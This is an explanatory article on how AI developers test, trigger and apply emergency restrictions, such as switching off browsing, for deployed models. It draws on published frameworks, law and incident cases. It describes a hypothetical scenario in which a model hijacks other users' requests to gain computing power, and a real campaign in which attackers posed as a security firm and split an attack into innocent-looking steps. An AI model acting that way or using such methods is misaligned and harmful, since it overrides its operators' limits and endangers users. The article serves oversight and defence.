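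Engineers must also choose what the software does when the control itself breaks. After the outage, Cloudflare said it would make more of its systems "fail open", meaning they let traffic through when a setting is faulty. This makes sense for a firewall whose customers mainly want their websites to stay up, but a browsing restriction that failed open would let browsing resume. The developer probably wants the browsing tool alone to "fail closed", so that a faulty setting blocks browsing without stopping the whole chat service. Only a test with a deliberately broken setting can show whether it does.

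### Designing the exercises

The *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan, Burke and colleagues, 2006), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between exercises for people and tests of systems. In a tabletop exercise, staff meet to discuss what they would do in an emergency. In a functional exercise, they carry out their duties in a simulated emergency. A test measures whether a system works in conditions as close as possible to normal operation.

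For each of these, the guide asks organisers to set the objectives and scope first, then choose participants and appoint one person to lead and another to record what happens. Afterwards they write a report that lists what went wrong and recommends changes to the plan. The guide covers ordinary computer systems, so an AI developer has to add some steps, above all a search for routes to the web that the restriction missed.

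A discussion exercise is the easiest way to start. The leader might announce that it is six o'clock on a Friday evening and that a journalist has found people using the browsing tool to compile strangers' addresses. The leader then adds that the engineer who knows the search system is on a flight, a partner cloud's emergency number goes to voicemail, and a hospital has called to say that it depends on the tool. Within two hours the group will probably find several questions that nobody can answer, such as who may approve the restriction or who holds the password for the settings. But people in the exercise describe the system as they believe it to be, so a discussion would not have revealed the fault in Cloudflare's killswitch, which its engineers believed was working.

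The developer can test a restriction by switching browsing off for, say, 1% of accounts for an hour and comparing them with the rest. It should select accounts rather than individual requests, because with randomly selected requests an agent would lose the tool, get it back and lose it again during a single task, which would not happen in a real restriction. The trial shows whether customers' software crashes and whether the model reports that it couldn't look something up or makes up an answer.

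The developer can test a stricter filter without blocking any extra requests by running the new threshold alongside the old one and recording what it would have blocked. Staff then read a random sample of the flagged requests to see how many were harmless. A sample of 400 estimates the harmless share to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Privacy rules may limit what staff can read, and some customers' contracts require the developer to keep no record of their requests, so the sample may leave out the businesses that a strict filter would hurt most.

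The developer needs to run a timed live drill, in which it applies the restriction to all users for a few minutes. A small trial can't show how long a change takes to reach every machine, or whether a fallback still works when everyone needs it at once. The staff on duty shouldn't know the time in advance, because the drill also tests their response.

A fair objection to live drills is that they restrict access for people who have done nothing wrong, when there is no emergency. Some of those people may need the tool urgently. A developer can reduce the harm by telling customers which week a drill will happen, exempting customers whose work affects safety, and choosing a quiet hour. Each of these precautions makes the drill less realistic. The drill doesn't test how exempt customers would cope, and a fallback that works during a quiet hour may fail during a busy one.

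Drilling first on the company's own staff is a sensible compromise, and the survey's insistence on internal deployments supports this. Staff use many of the same tools as the public, and an internal drill doesn't disrupt outside users. But there is good reason to test both the internal and public switches, because internal tools often run through separate systems with separate permissions, so a successful drill of one switch doesn't show that the other works.

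### Searching for routes that stay open

During a drill that turns off browsing, a separate team should try to browse anyway. The team should test each place where a tool or usage rate can be cut, with every model, app, API version and partner cloud. They also need to have some agents and batch jobs running when the restriction begins, to find out whether it applies to work already in progress.

A model's answer is poor evidence of whether it reached the web. The model may guess a fact correctly from its training data, or claim to have searched when it hasn't. The team can get better evidence by putting up a web page at a long random address that nobody else knows, with a random code on it, and asking the model to open it. If the page's server records a visit, a request got past the restriction. If the code then appears in the answer, the model also received the page's contents. The team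 has to create the page after the restriction starts, so that no saved copy exists. To check whether saved copies are still available, it needs a second page that the developer's systems stored before the restriction.

The random page reveals routes that the developer has forgotten, such as curl. The search server's records can show that searches stopped, but not whether an agent used curl instead.

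The team has to test customer-run tools by setting one up as a customer would. It can write its own browser function, give it a nondescript name such as "get_record", and check whether the model still calls it with browsing switched off. If it does, the browsing switch covers only hosted tools.

### Practising the return

The developer needs to separately rehearse turning a tool back on, because agents that stalled during the restriction may all retry in the same minute, and the load can crash the search servers. The developer can avoid this by restoring the tool to a few users at a time or by keeping a temporary rate limit.

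Lifting the restrictions after a drill can also leave customers with the wrong settings. Suppose a customer had limited its employees to 20 approved websites before the drill. If the emergency switch overwrote that list and the restoration replaced it with the standard setting, those employees could now browse anywhere. The team should record the settings before the drill and compare them afterwards. A drill can't settle what evidence should justify lifting a real restriction.

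### What to measure

A drill gives a developer something to compare from one year to the next only if staff define the measures before they start.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the first credible report to the order to restrict |
| Time to full effect | From the order to the last call that gets through |
| Coverage | Share of attempted calls that fail during the restriction, counted for each surface |
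| Wrongful blocks | Requests that the developer meant to allow but that fail |
| Time to restore | From the order to restore until everything works as before |

Engineers can easily spend their effort on applying a restriction faster when most of the delay comes from deciding to impose it. Suppose a service handles a million browsing calls a day, or about 694 a minute. If managers take two hours to decide to turn browsing off, about 83,000 calls go through before the order. The service's machines then refresh their settings at random moments over five minutes, so on average half of the calls in that time, or about 1,700, still go through. Halving the decision time would stop more than 40,000 calls, while halving the refresh time would stop fewer than 900.

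The GPT-4o rollback had a similar pattern, although both delays were far longer. OpenAI took about two days to conclude that it had a problem and then about one day to complete the rollback.

A restriction often takes effect for most users within seconds but reaches the last few much later. When measuring time to full effect, a developer should therefore report both when 99% of calls to the restricted tool fail and when all of them do. The 99% figure alone would miss an old phone app that goes on offering the tool for a week.

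A single average is a misleading measure of coverage. Suppose 98% of browsing calls come through the developer's own app and API, where the restriction blocks all of them, and 2% come through a partner cloud, where it blocks none. Average coverage is 98%, but anyone who opens an account with the partner can browse as freely as before.

What counts as a wrongful block depends on the control. A developer that switches off browsing accepts that every harmless search will fail, so the wrongful blocks are failures elsewhere, such as a spreadsheet task that fails because switching off browsing also disabled code execution. With a stricter filter, the wrongful blocks are the harmless requests it stops, and these are usually its main drawback.

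### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that the team makes 300 attempts to browse during a drill and all of them fail. This does not show that the restriction has no leaks. Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt gets through, and assume that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the largest leak rate that fits the result reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

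(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With 95% confidence, the leak rate is at most about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a test with no leaks would have happened less than 5% of the time. When no attempt leaks, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this limit.

At a million attempted calls a day, a 1% rate would let 10,000 through. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 10,000. To bring the limit down to one call a day, the team would need to make about three million attempts and have every one blocked, and only software could make that many.

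If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%. More importantly, the team should find out how the call got through, block that route and restart the test. The 299 failed attempts don't count towards the new test, because the system has changed.

The assumption of independence is usually false, because a restriction often works on one surface and fails completely on another. This is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. If the team makes all 300 attempts through the current version of the website, the results don't show whether the restriction works on a partner cloud.

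Spreading the attempts across surfaces helps, but it makes the estimate for each surface less precise. If 30 attempts on each of ten surfaces produce no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate for any one surface is still about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% for every surface takes 300 attempts on each, or 3,000 in all.

The developer often doesn't need to sample traffic from hosted tools. For example, it can count every search its servers run after the restriction takes effect, which is better than estimating from 300 attempts. Estimating from a sample is more useful where the developer has no complete record, as with filters for customer-run tools.

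A drill can't test a route that the team didn't think of or that didn't exist yet, however many attempts it includes. If a developer adds a browsing feature in March, a drill from January won't cover it, even though that drill would still satisfy the survey's 12-month rule. It is better to repeat the search for open routes whenever the company launches a tool, changes a surface or signs a new cloud partner, and to keep the yearly drill for everything else.

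## Deciding whether to restrict, and how widely

A developer with working switches for restricting a model still has to decide when to use them. It will decide faster if it has already settled what evidence requires a decision (the trigger) and who may make it.

O'Brien and colleagues want a process that imposes restrictions when they are needed and only then. An emergency is a poor time to design one, because the evidence is incomplete, senior staff may be asleep, and managers who expect a restriction to drive away customers have a reason to wait for better proof. Agreeing in advance on what triggers a restriction doesn't remove that pressure, but it means anyone who wants to ignore the trigger has to argue for doing so.

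### What should trigger a decision

O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting a threshold for each danger and an action to take when it is crossed. In their example about biological weapons, the threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a new dangerous pathogen, or a harmless organism with the same abilities. The company then calls an emergency meeting to limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it has a fix. Including the harmless organism lets the company act before anyone has designed a weapon.

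Automatic triggers respond faster than people, but how well they work depends a lot on how the company defines them. In another of the paper's scenarios, a model with internet access starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power for a task. About 15% of replies stop making sense. Roughly a tenth of those go to a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, and the rest go to software. When unsatisfactory replies reach 3%, an automatic rule blocks access for all but a few essential customers.

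If the 3% is a share of all replies, this rule works slowly. When the fault affects 15% of replies and people see a tenth of them, reports make up only 1.5% of all replies, even if everyone who sees a bad reply reports it. Reports reach 3% once the fault affects 30% of replies, which takes about another hour. If the 3% is a share of the replies people see, reports could pass it within minutes, but so could reports of an ordinary bug that annoys people.

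Many warnings come from outside the company's monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employees, users, regulators and the press among its sources of warnings, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) adds public comments on X. If a company restricted a model only after its own systems confirmed a report, it would miss harms those systems can't detect, such as what a stalker does with an address.

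Triggers that go off too often are also dangerous, because staff start to treat alerts as false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as stricter output filters, and a high one for severe responses, such as a shutdown.

OpenAI sets a deadline for deciding whether to pause some of its own work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch for unauthorized access, data theft and similar behaviour by models. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

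The rule is useful because it requires a pause when there is uncertainty, whereas most organisations would keep deliberating. But it covers training and evaluations that involve tools, and tool use by Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. It is triggered by the models' own actions, not by customer misuse. Pausing a training run by mistake wastes OpenAI's time and money. Switching off public browsing by mistake also deprives millions of other people of a tool they use, so a company could reasonably demand stronger evidence, or allow more than 30 minutes, before doing it.

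### Who may give the order

O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the work to a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks around the clock. They leave open how a company should divide the authority to restrict the model, but their scenario about the hijacked requests shows why the team needs some of it. In the scenario, the automatic rule leaves the essential customers connected, and about 15% of their requests still go wrong. By 5 a.m. the team has worked out that something has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the team's leader shuts the model down without calling them, as the written plan allows.

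Some decisions have to be automatic. If a model writes out a pathogen design, a filter has to block it, because a person who reviews the reply a minute later is too late. People need to handle cases that nobody foresaw or where the evidence needs interpreting.

An AI company could give more than one person the power to restrict a model. Toyota gave every production-line worker a cord that could halt the line, and Amazon lets customer-service staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects. But if hundreds of employees can switch off browsing for ten million people, somebody will eventually do it for a bad reason.

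A sensible compromise is to let junior staff impose limited restrictions quickly, but require a senior person to take responsibility for long ones. The person on duty might be able to switch off one tool for four hours, after which it comes back on unless a named executive extends the restriction. Withdrawing the whole model might need approval from two executives, each with a deputy.

### What the companies have published

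The large developers' published safety frameworks are much more specific about releasing a model than about restricting one already in use.

| Company | What it may do to a deployed model | Condition | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Mitigate and contain" the incident | A safety incident, if action is necessary | None | Response teams, with no role named |
| Google | Update its safeguards | New information from monitoring or incidents | None | An unnamed "governance function" reviews major changes |
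| xAI | Revoke accounts or temporarily shut down the system | Active misuse, or an unjustified increase in risk | None | No role named for the order |

xAI is the most explicit of the three. It says that it may "temporarily fully shut down" a system if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk. The shutdown would last until xAI had a more targeted response. This is a good order for a fast-moving danger, because the company acts widely at first and narrows the restriction as it learns more. But "may" commits xAI to nothing, and the framework doesn't explain how large an increase in risk would be enough.

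OpenAI keeps its procedures for judging severity and notifying staff in an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, separate from its public *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework doesn't name any particular restriction, but it gives a clearer structure for release decisions. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI began revising the framework in August 2026.

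Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, contains triggers called "alert thresholds". When a model reaches one, Google assesses the danger and draws up a response plan. These thresholds concern what a model can do, such as whether it could greatly help with a cyberattack, so a model can stay below all of them while thousands of people use it to find home addresses. Google's possible safeguards include action against accounts and fixes for jailbreaks. For the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, they also include limits on what the model can access or do, which is the closest Google comes to describing a tool restriction.

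Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly covers recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The company's response to incidents is in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with a California law. That framework names an incident commander, which is a good start, but naming one doesn't settle how much evidence the commander needs before switching off a tool for everyone.

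METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework. In the 2025 version of the framework, Meta commits to stop developing any model it rates as critical risk and not to release any model it rates as high risk. These commitments apply before release, and Meta can't take back the weights it has already published for many of its models.

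Companies have some good reasons to be vague. Abusers could use a published threshold to learn how much they can do before anyone reacts, and no company can list every emergency in advance. A less respectable reason may be that companies don't want to be held to their promises. Anthropic says the Californian law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise very little. A company could still publish the maximum time it will take to decide and the role responsible for the decision, since neither would help an attacker much.

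### Who can force a restriction

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to comply with their duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

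The Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The article doesn't mention browsing or other tools, although switching off a tool could count as reducing a risk.

The procedure suits a danger that lasts for months better than a sudden one. The Commission can ask for documents, test the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. In an emergency, a developer will almost always have to act before any of these steps is complete.

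Other authorities can use laws that weren't written for frontier models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the country's data-protection authority intervened, and in June 2026 a US government order using export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for everyone. The main duties under the Californian law, as Anthropic describes them, are instead to publish a safety framework, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

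Governments can also apply pressure without issuing an order. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that in June 2026 the government "asked" OpenAI to limit its new model to a small group of partners and approved each one. The commerce secretary reportedly warned the company not to go ahead without agreement from more agencies. The review behind the request was officially voluntary, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The request came before public release, so no users lost a service, but a similar request about a deployed model would be hard to refuse.

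### From one account to the whole model

A developer should normally choose the narrowest measure that will stop enough of the harm in time. Developers often don't know which measure that is, so they need to know what would make a narrow measure fail.

| Measure | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts | The culprits are few and traceable | They are unknown, or quickly open new accounts |
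| Limit a group | The danger comes mainly from one region, product or type of customer | The developer can't tell who belongs to the group |
| Throttle everyone | The harm needs many requests | One reply is enough |
| Tighten filters | Harmful requests look different from ordinary ones | Abusers split the task into innocent steps |
| Remove a tool for everyone | The harm depends on that tool | Abusers have their own version of it |
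| Withdraw the model | Narrower measures have failed and the danger is grave | Other models can do the same thing |

The order is approximate. A mild throttle can disrupt users less than a strict filter, and losing browsing hardly matters to someone who only uses the model to translate letters.

#### GTG-1002: a case for account bans

Anthropic described a serious case of customer misuse in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. A group used the programming agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and gave Claude the attack in small technical pieces. Anthropic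 estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers. Everyone else could keep using Claude Code.

Switching off Anthropic's web search for all users would have done very little to stop this campaign, because the group ran its own tools, which were ordinary hacking software such as network scanners and password crackers. Refusing every customer-run tool would have worked, but it would have made Claude Code nearly useless to the programmers who depend on it.

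A throttle would have had more effect, because Claude was making several requests a second at the campaign's peak. A limit of six requests a minute would slow an account making three a second, or 180 a minute, to a thirtieth of its speed. But the group could have recovered that speed by using 30 accounts, which a state could get without much difficulty. Lowering a filter's threshold would probably have caught little, since the individual requests looked like normal security work.

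Bans were therefore a reasonable choice, mainly because Anthropic could trace the accounts, but accounts it hadn't yet identified could continue for up to ten days. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders sometimes let an attacker continue for a while to learn who it is and what it wants. Waiting is easier to justify when the attacker is reading documents than when it is about to shut down a hospital. Almost everything public about the response comes from Anthropic, so outsiders can't judge whether a faster response was possible.

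#### When nobody knows whom to ban

In the prompt-limit scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, journalists reveal that unknown people are using AI agents to destabilise a small country. The manager of the company's security operations centre takes the matter to the head of security and arranges an emergency meeting.

The company quickly decides to bring back the old hourly limit because it did much of the work in advance. It has a plan for when users extend a model in a way that creates new dangers, and a list of approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, who keep their higher limits. Staff contact safety-critical customers who aren't on the list to discuss other systems they could use, and inform the government and other developers.

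A list of approved accounts has to exist before the emergency, because once it starts, every large customer will claim to be critical and nobody will have time to check. Being on the list also makes an account more valuable to steal.

The paper's scenario about a full withdrawal depends on that last problem. Someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to write attacks that get past the filters of a second, more capable model. The second model starts giving out dangerous information, including a way to make airborne rabies, and its developer can't repair the filters fast enough. The developer considers keeping the service open for approved customers but decides that attackers could use the leaked model to break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

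### Weighing harm against lost use

A simple rule can help with the choice. Keep a restriction in place while

*p* × *H* × *e* × (1 − *s*) > *c* × *U* × *T*

The left side is the harm the restriction is expected to prevent. *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *H* is the harm it would do, *e* is the share of that harm that depends on the restricted capability, and *s* is the share that would continue by another route, such as a rival's model. The right side is the loss to users. *c* is the average loss per user per hour, *U* is the number of users, and *T* is the number of hours.

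Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that people are using browsing for a large fraud that would cost victims $500 million. Browsing is needed for 80% of the harm, and half of that would move elsewhere. The expected benefit of switching it off is

0.2 × $500 million × 0.8 × 0.5 = $40 million

If the restriction costs each of 10 million users an average of five cents an hour, it costs $500,000 an hour. The two sides are equal after 80 hours ($40 million ÷ $500,000). The five cents is an average over everyone, including people who are asleep. If one user in a hundred needs browsing in a given hour, that average means a loss of $5 for each of them.

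The result changes a great deal with *p* and *s*. With the other figures fixed, the break-even times are as follows.

| | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.05 | 32 hours | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| *p* = 0.2 | 128 hours | 80 hours | 16 hours |
| *p* = 0.5 | 320 hours | 200 hours | 40 hours |

All of these inputs are plausible early in an emergency, and they produce answers ranging from four hours to almost two weeks, so a developer can't use the rule to decide exactly when to stop. The rule is more useful for finding which unknown matters most, and for spotting a decision that makes sense only if the threat is nearly certain or nobody can go elsewhere.

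The 80 hours also depend on the restriction preventing the whole expected $40 million, which it does only if the developer can remove the danger before browsing returns. If the fraud starts again afterwards, the restriction has delayed the harm without preventing much of it. The rule therefore favours switching browsing off when the developer expects to have a narrower remedy, such as a retrained filter or a list of accounts to ban, within 80 hours.

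The decision also depends on how soon the harm would happen. If the $40 million of preventable harm would build up evenly over 1,000 hours, a restriction prevents only $40,000 of it an hour and costs $500,000 an hour, so the developer should leave browsing on while it works on the remedy. If the same harm would all happen in the next 20 hours, the restriction prevents $2 million of it an hour and is clearly worthwhile.

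The developer should also compare a restriction with the next-best measure rather than with doing nothing. If account bans alone would prevent 60% of the harm, switching off browsing as well would prevent only the remaining 40%, or $16 million, and the break-even point would fall to 32 hours.

New evidence should change the answer. Say that investigators would find proof within a day in 70% of cases where the threat is real, and they find none. The chance that it is real falls to

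(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

The expected benefit of continuing is then about $14 million, which justifies about 28 more hours. The cost of the first day no longer matters, because the developer can't recover it.

#### Why the inputs are hard to know

A developer can estimate *U* well from its records, and *e* fairly well if the misuse leaves traces in them. Estimating the other quantities is mostly a matter of judgement. A first report may be mistaken or exaggerated, and people with different interests will estimate *p* differently. The worst outcomes are rare, so past incidents provide little evidence about *H*. The value of *c* depends on what people were doing and what fallback they have.

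The developer can hardly measure *s*, because it can see abusers leave but not where they go. It is also easy to miscalculate *s* by counting abusers instead of the harm they cause. Suppose one abuser in ten is skilled, the skilled ones cause $400 million of the $500 million in harm, and 90% of the skilled abusers and 10% of the others would move to another model. Counting abusers gives an *s* of 0.18 and a break-even of about 131 hours. Counting harm gives 0.74 and about 42 hours, which is the right figure because the abusers who cause the most harm are also the most likely to move to another model.

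Money is also a bad measure of some harms. The rule treats a murder by a stalker as equivalent to slightly annoying a large enough number of people. A company that rejects this can set a limit on harm that no amount of convenience justifies exceeding, and use the rule only for harms below that limit.

### When misuse moves to another model

Removing browsing from one chatbot won't stop a determined stalker for long, because they can open another within a minute, and an ordinary search engine may be enough to find a home address. The restriction still stops people who won't make even that effort, and it may interrupt an automated operation built around one company's model.

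Abusers can also turn to models with published weights, so how far those models lag behind the best hosted ones roughly indicates how long a restriction on a new ability can stay effective. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that models with published weights trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Most leading Chinese models have published weights, and in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

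These lags are averages over general ability, so they can be badly wrong for a particular kind of misuse. Open models have been able to search the web and summarise the results for years, so their lag in finding home addresses is zero. It was also zero for the exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5, since Kimi K2.7 could reproduce it. A restriction is more effective when only one company's newest model has the dangerous ability. It may then delay misuse by several months, which is valuable if others use that time, for example to repair the software that the model can attack.

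Some developers already allow for displacement in their rules. When Google judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

The reasoning is sound for one company but can go wrong when every company uses it. Suppose three developers offer equally useful browsing, and each expects 90% of the harm to move elsewhere if it restricts alone. Each then has a break-even of 16 hours. If all three restrict together and only 40% of the harm moves, to open models, the break-even rises to 96 hours for each. A 48-hour restriction is therefore worthwhile if all three restrict together, but not if one restricts alone. This is a strong reason to warn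 other developers early, as the company does in the prompt-limit scenario. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree among themselves, so a government might have to coordinate the restriction.

### Acting early and restricting the innocent

The best argument for acting early is that restricting a model unnecessarily is easier to undo than restricting it too late. A developer can turn browsing back on the next day, but it can't take back a pathogen design, or an address given to a stalker, once the model has provided it. Proof that a restriction is needed often comes only after someone has been harmed. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want to make it easier for companies to restrict a model as a precaution.

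A company that follows this advice will often restrict a model when there is no real threat. At *p* = 0.2, this happens in eight of every ten emergencies. If each restriction lasts 24 hours, which gives the developer enough time to find a remedy, it costs $12 million. Ten restrictions then cost $120 million and prevent $400 million of harm, $200 million in each of the two real cases. The policy is worth having, although most of the restrictions will look like mistakes afterwards.

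The people harmed by those mistakes can fairly complain that they did nothing wrong, had no say, and see most of the benefit go to others. An average loss of five cents an hour obscures much larger losses for some users, such as a blind person who relies on the model to read web pages or a small firm whose product stops working. O'Brien and colleagues accept that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in some industries. Repeated false alarms also push customers towards competitors, who may be less careful, and make the next restriction harder to justify.

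These objections are stronger against a long restriction than against the first few hours of one. A restriction does relatively little harm in those hours, when the developer knows least and learns fastest. After several days, the developer should have either better evidence or a narrower restriction, and a danger it still can't rule out is a weak reason to keep ten million people from using a tool. The developer can avoid most of this problem by making early restrictions expire unless a named person renews them with published reasons.

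The prompt limit in the scenario can still pass the test if it costs people very little, even though it lasts for several months and so seems to break this principle. Over three months, or about 2,190 hours, a benefit of $40 million spread over 10 million users justifies a cost of about 0.18 cents per user per hour. Most people never reach an hourly limit on prompts, so the limit could plausibly cost that little. Switching off browsing for three months would almost certainly cost more.

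## Applying the restriction and keeping essential services running

Suppose unknown customers are using a model's web browsing to compile strangers' addresses, and the developer has decided to switch browsing off for everyone. The steps below are in a sensible order, but the times are only illustrative and several steps overlap.

| Time after the order | Job |
|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | Stop the automatic deletion of records |
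| First 10 minutes | Switch off browsing, starting with the servers that run it |
| First hour | Try to browse on every surface, and deal with agents in mid-task |
| First hour | Call safety-critical customers, then notify everyone else |
| First day | Work out which authorities to notify, and by when |
| From the first hour onwards | Watch for side effects |

O'Brien and colleagues start their sequence with a call to government agencies and other developers. That works if someone is free to make the call. Otherwise the restriction should come first, because the misuse continues during the call.

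Containment stops harm from spreading, while remediation fixes its cause. If abusers are using the model to find people's addresses, switching off browsing is containment. It comes too late for people whose addresses are already circulating, but it protects those the abusers haven't looked up yet. Remediation, such as retraining a filter, takes longer and needs its own tests in case the repair creates a new fault.

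### Saving the evidence

Evidence of misuse can disappear quickly. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, the warning signs are often scattered, and systems may have overwritten them by the time a company notices an incident. Copying a day's records from a large service could take hours, and the developer shouldn't leave browsing on while it waits. Suspending automatic deletion may take only one settings change, and staff can copy the records later.

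The restriction can destroy evidence. If engineers shut down the hosted workspaces where agents run, they may lose the files and command histories inside. Closing the workspaces' outgoing connection instead stops the browsing and leaves the files in place. Engineers should also keep the exact versions of the model, filters and settings, because once they retrain a filter, they may be unable to reproduce how the abusers got past the old one.

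Under the EU's AI Act, a provider investigating an incident with a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). The rule doesn't cover general-purpose models, but their developers could follow the same principle by keeping an untouched copy of the model and repairing another.

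Staff should write down what they observed separately from what they think it means, because early guesses can easily end up in the notice to customers. For example, they might observe that one account searched for 9,000 personal names and guess that a stalking ring is using the model.

### Applying the limit and confirming it

Engineers should close the search servers and the outgoing connection together, then remove browsing from the tool lists, and change the model's instructions last, since they are the weakest control. One person should keep a list of every surface and record when someone confirmed that browsing had stopped there. The hidden web page from the drills provides better confirmation than a partner's email saying the work is done.

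The developer has to decide separately how to handle agents that are in the middle of a task. When the searches cause the harm, as they do here, the developer has to stop them immediately. It can still let agents use their other tools to save what they have found and tell the user where they stopped. If the emergency called only for throttling, it might be better to let running tasks finish and slow the new ones. Batch jobs can wait in a queue so customers don't have to resubmit them.

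How much work is lost depends heavily on how often agents save their progress. Suppose the restriction interrupts 50,000 agents at random points in two-hour tasks. If none of them have saved anything, they lose an average of one hour each, or 50,000 hours in total. If they save every ten minutes, they lose an average of five minutes each, or about 4,200 hours in total.

When a search is blocked, the software that requested it should get an error message saying that the developer has restricted browsing and that the software shouldn't retry. Software that retries every failed call three times would turn a million calls a day into four million, which could overload systems that had nothing to do with the misuse. Staff should watch the load on other tools, customer complaints, and the number of answers that make claims about current facts without a source. They should also check whether the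 abusers have changed methods, for example by uploading screenshots of people-search sites.

### What to tell customers while attackers are reading

O'Brien and colleagues suggest dividing customers into tiers before an emergency. Safety-critical customers, such as developers of mental-health or cybersecurity apps, would be notified first and get help finding a replacement. Other businesses would be notified next. For individual subscribers, a public announcement, an email and later updates on the website may be enough.

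Abusers will discover that browsing is off as soon as they try it, so announcing it tells them almost nothing new. The notice should also say which surfaces are affected, when the restriction began, what users can do instead and when the next update will come. The developer should leave out how the abusers got past its safeguards, how it detected them, and any surfaces where browsing still works. It can publish more once it has closed those routes.

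Stricter safeguards are harder to announce because attackers may not notice an unannounced change to a filter for a while, which gives investigators time to identify them. But a programmer whose harmless request fails without explanation may waste a day looking for a fault in their own code. It is usually worth telling users whose requests are blocked that a temporary restriction applies. This gives attackers only a small advantage, since they can find the filter's limits by trial and error anyway.

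Warning customers in advance creates a similar conflict. A hospital would like ten minutes to switch to a backup, but a warning sent to a thousand customers may leak, and abusers could use those ten minutes to collect as many addresses as possible. Exempting the hospital for the first hour gives it time to switch without warning anyone else.

The notice can be vague as long as it isn't false. If the developer described the restriction as maintenance, customers might wait for browsing to return when they should be moving to a backup. A false notice may also be illegal if the danger is severe enough. California's frontier AI law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

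Other developers may need technical details that the public shouldn't have. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, although the Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear. O'Brien and colleagues point to the practice in ordinary software security of telling affected companies about a flaw before the public, which gives the companies time to fix it.

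### Reporting deadlines

The reporting deadlines depend on what happened, where the law applies, and what the developer knows. A restriction alone doesn't trigger a report under any of these rules.

| Rule | Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
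| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
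| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

#### The EU code

The EU deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Developers can follow the code or show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

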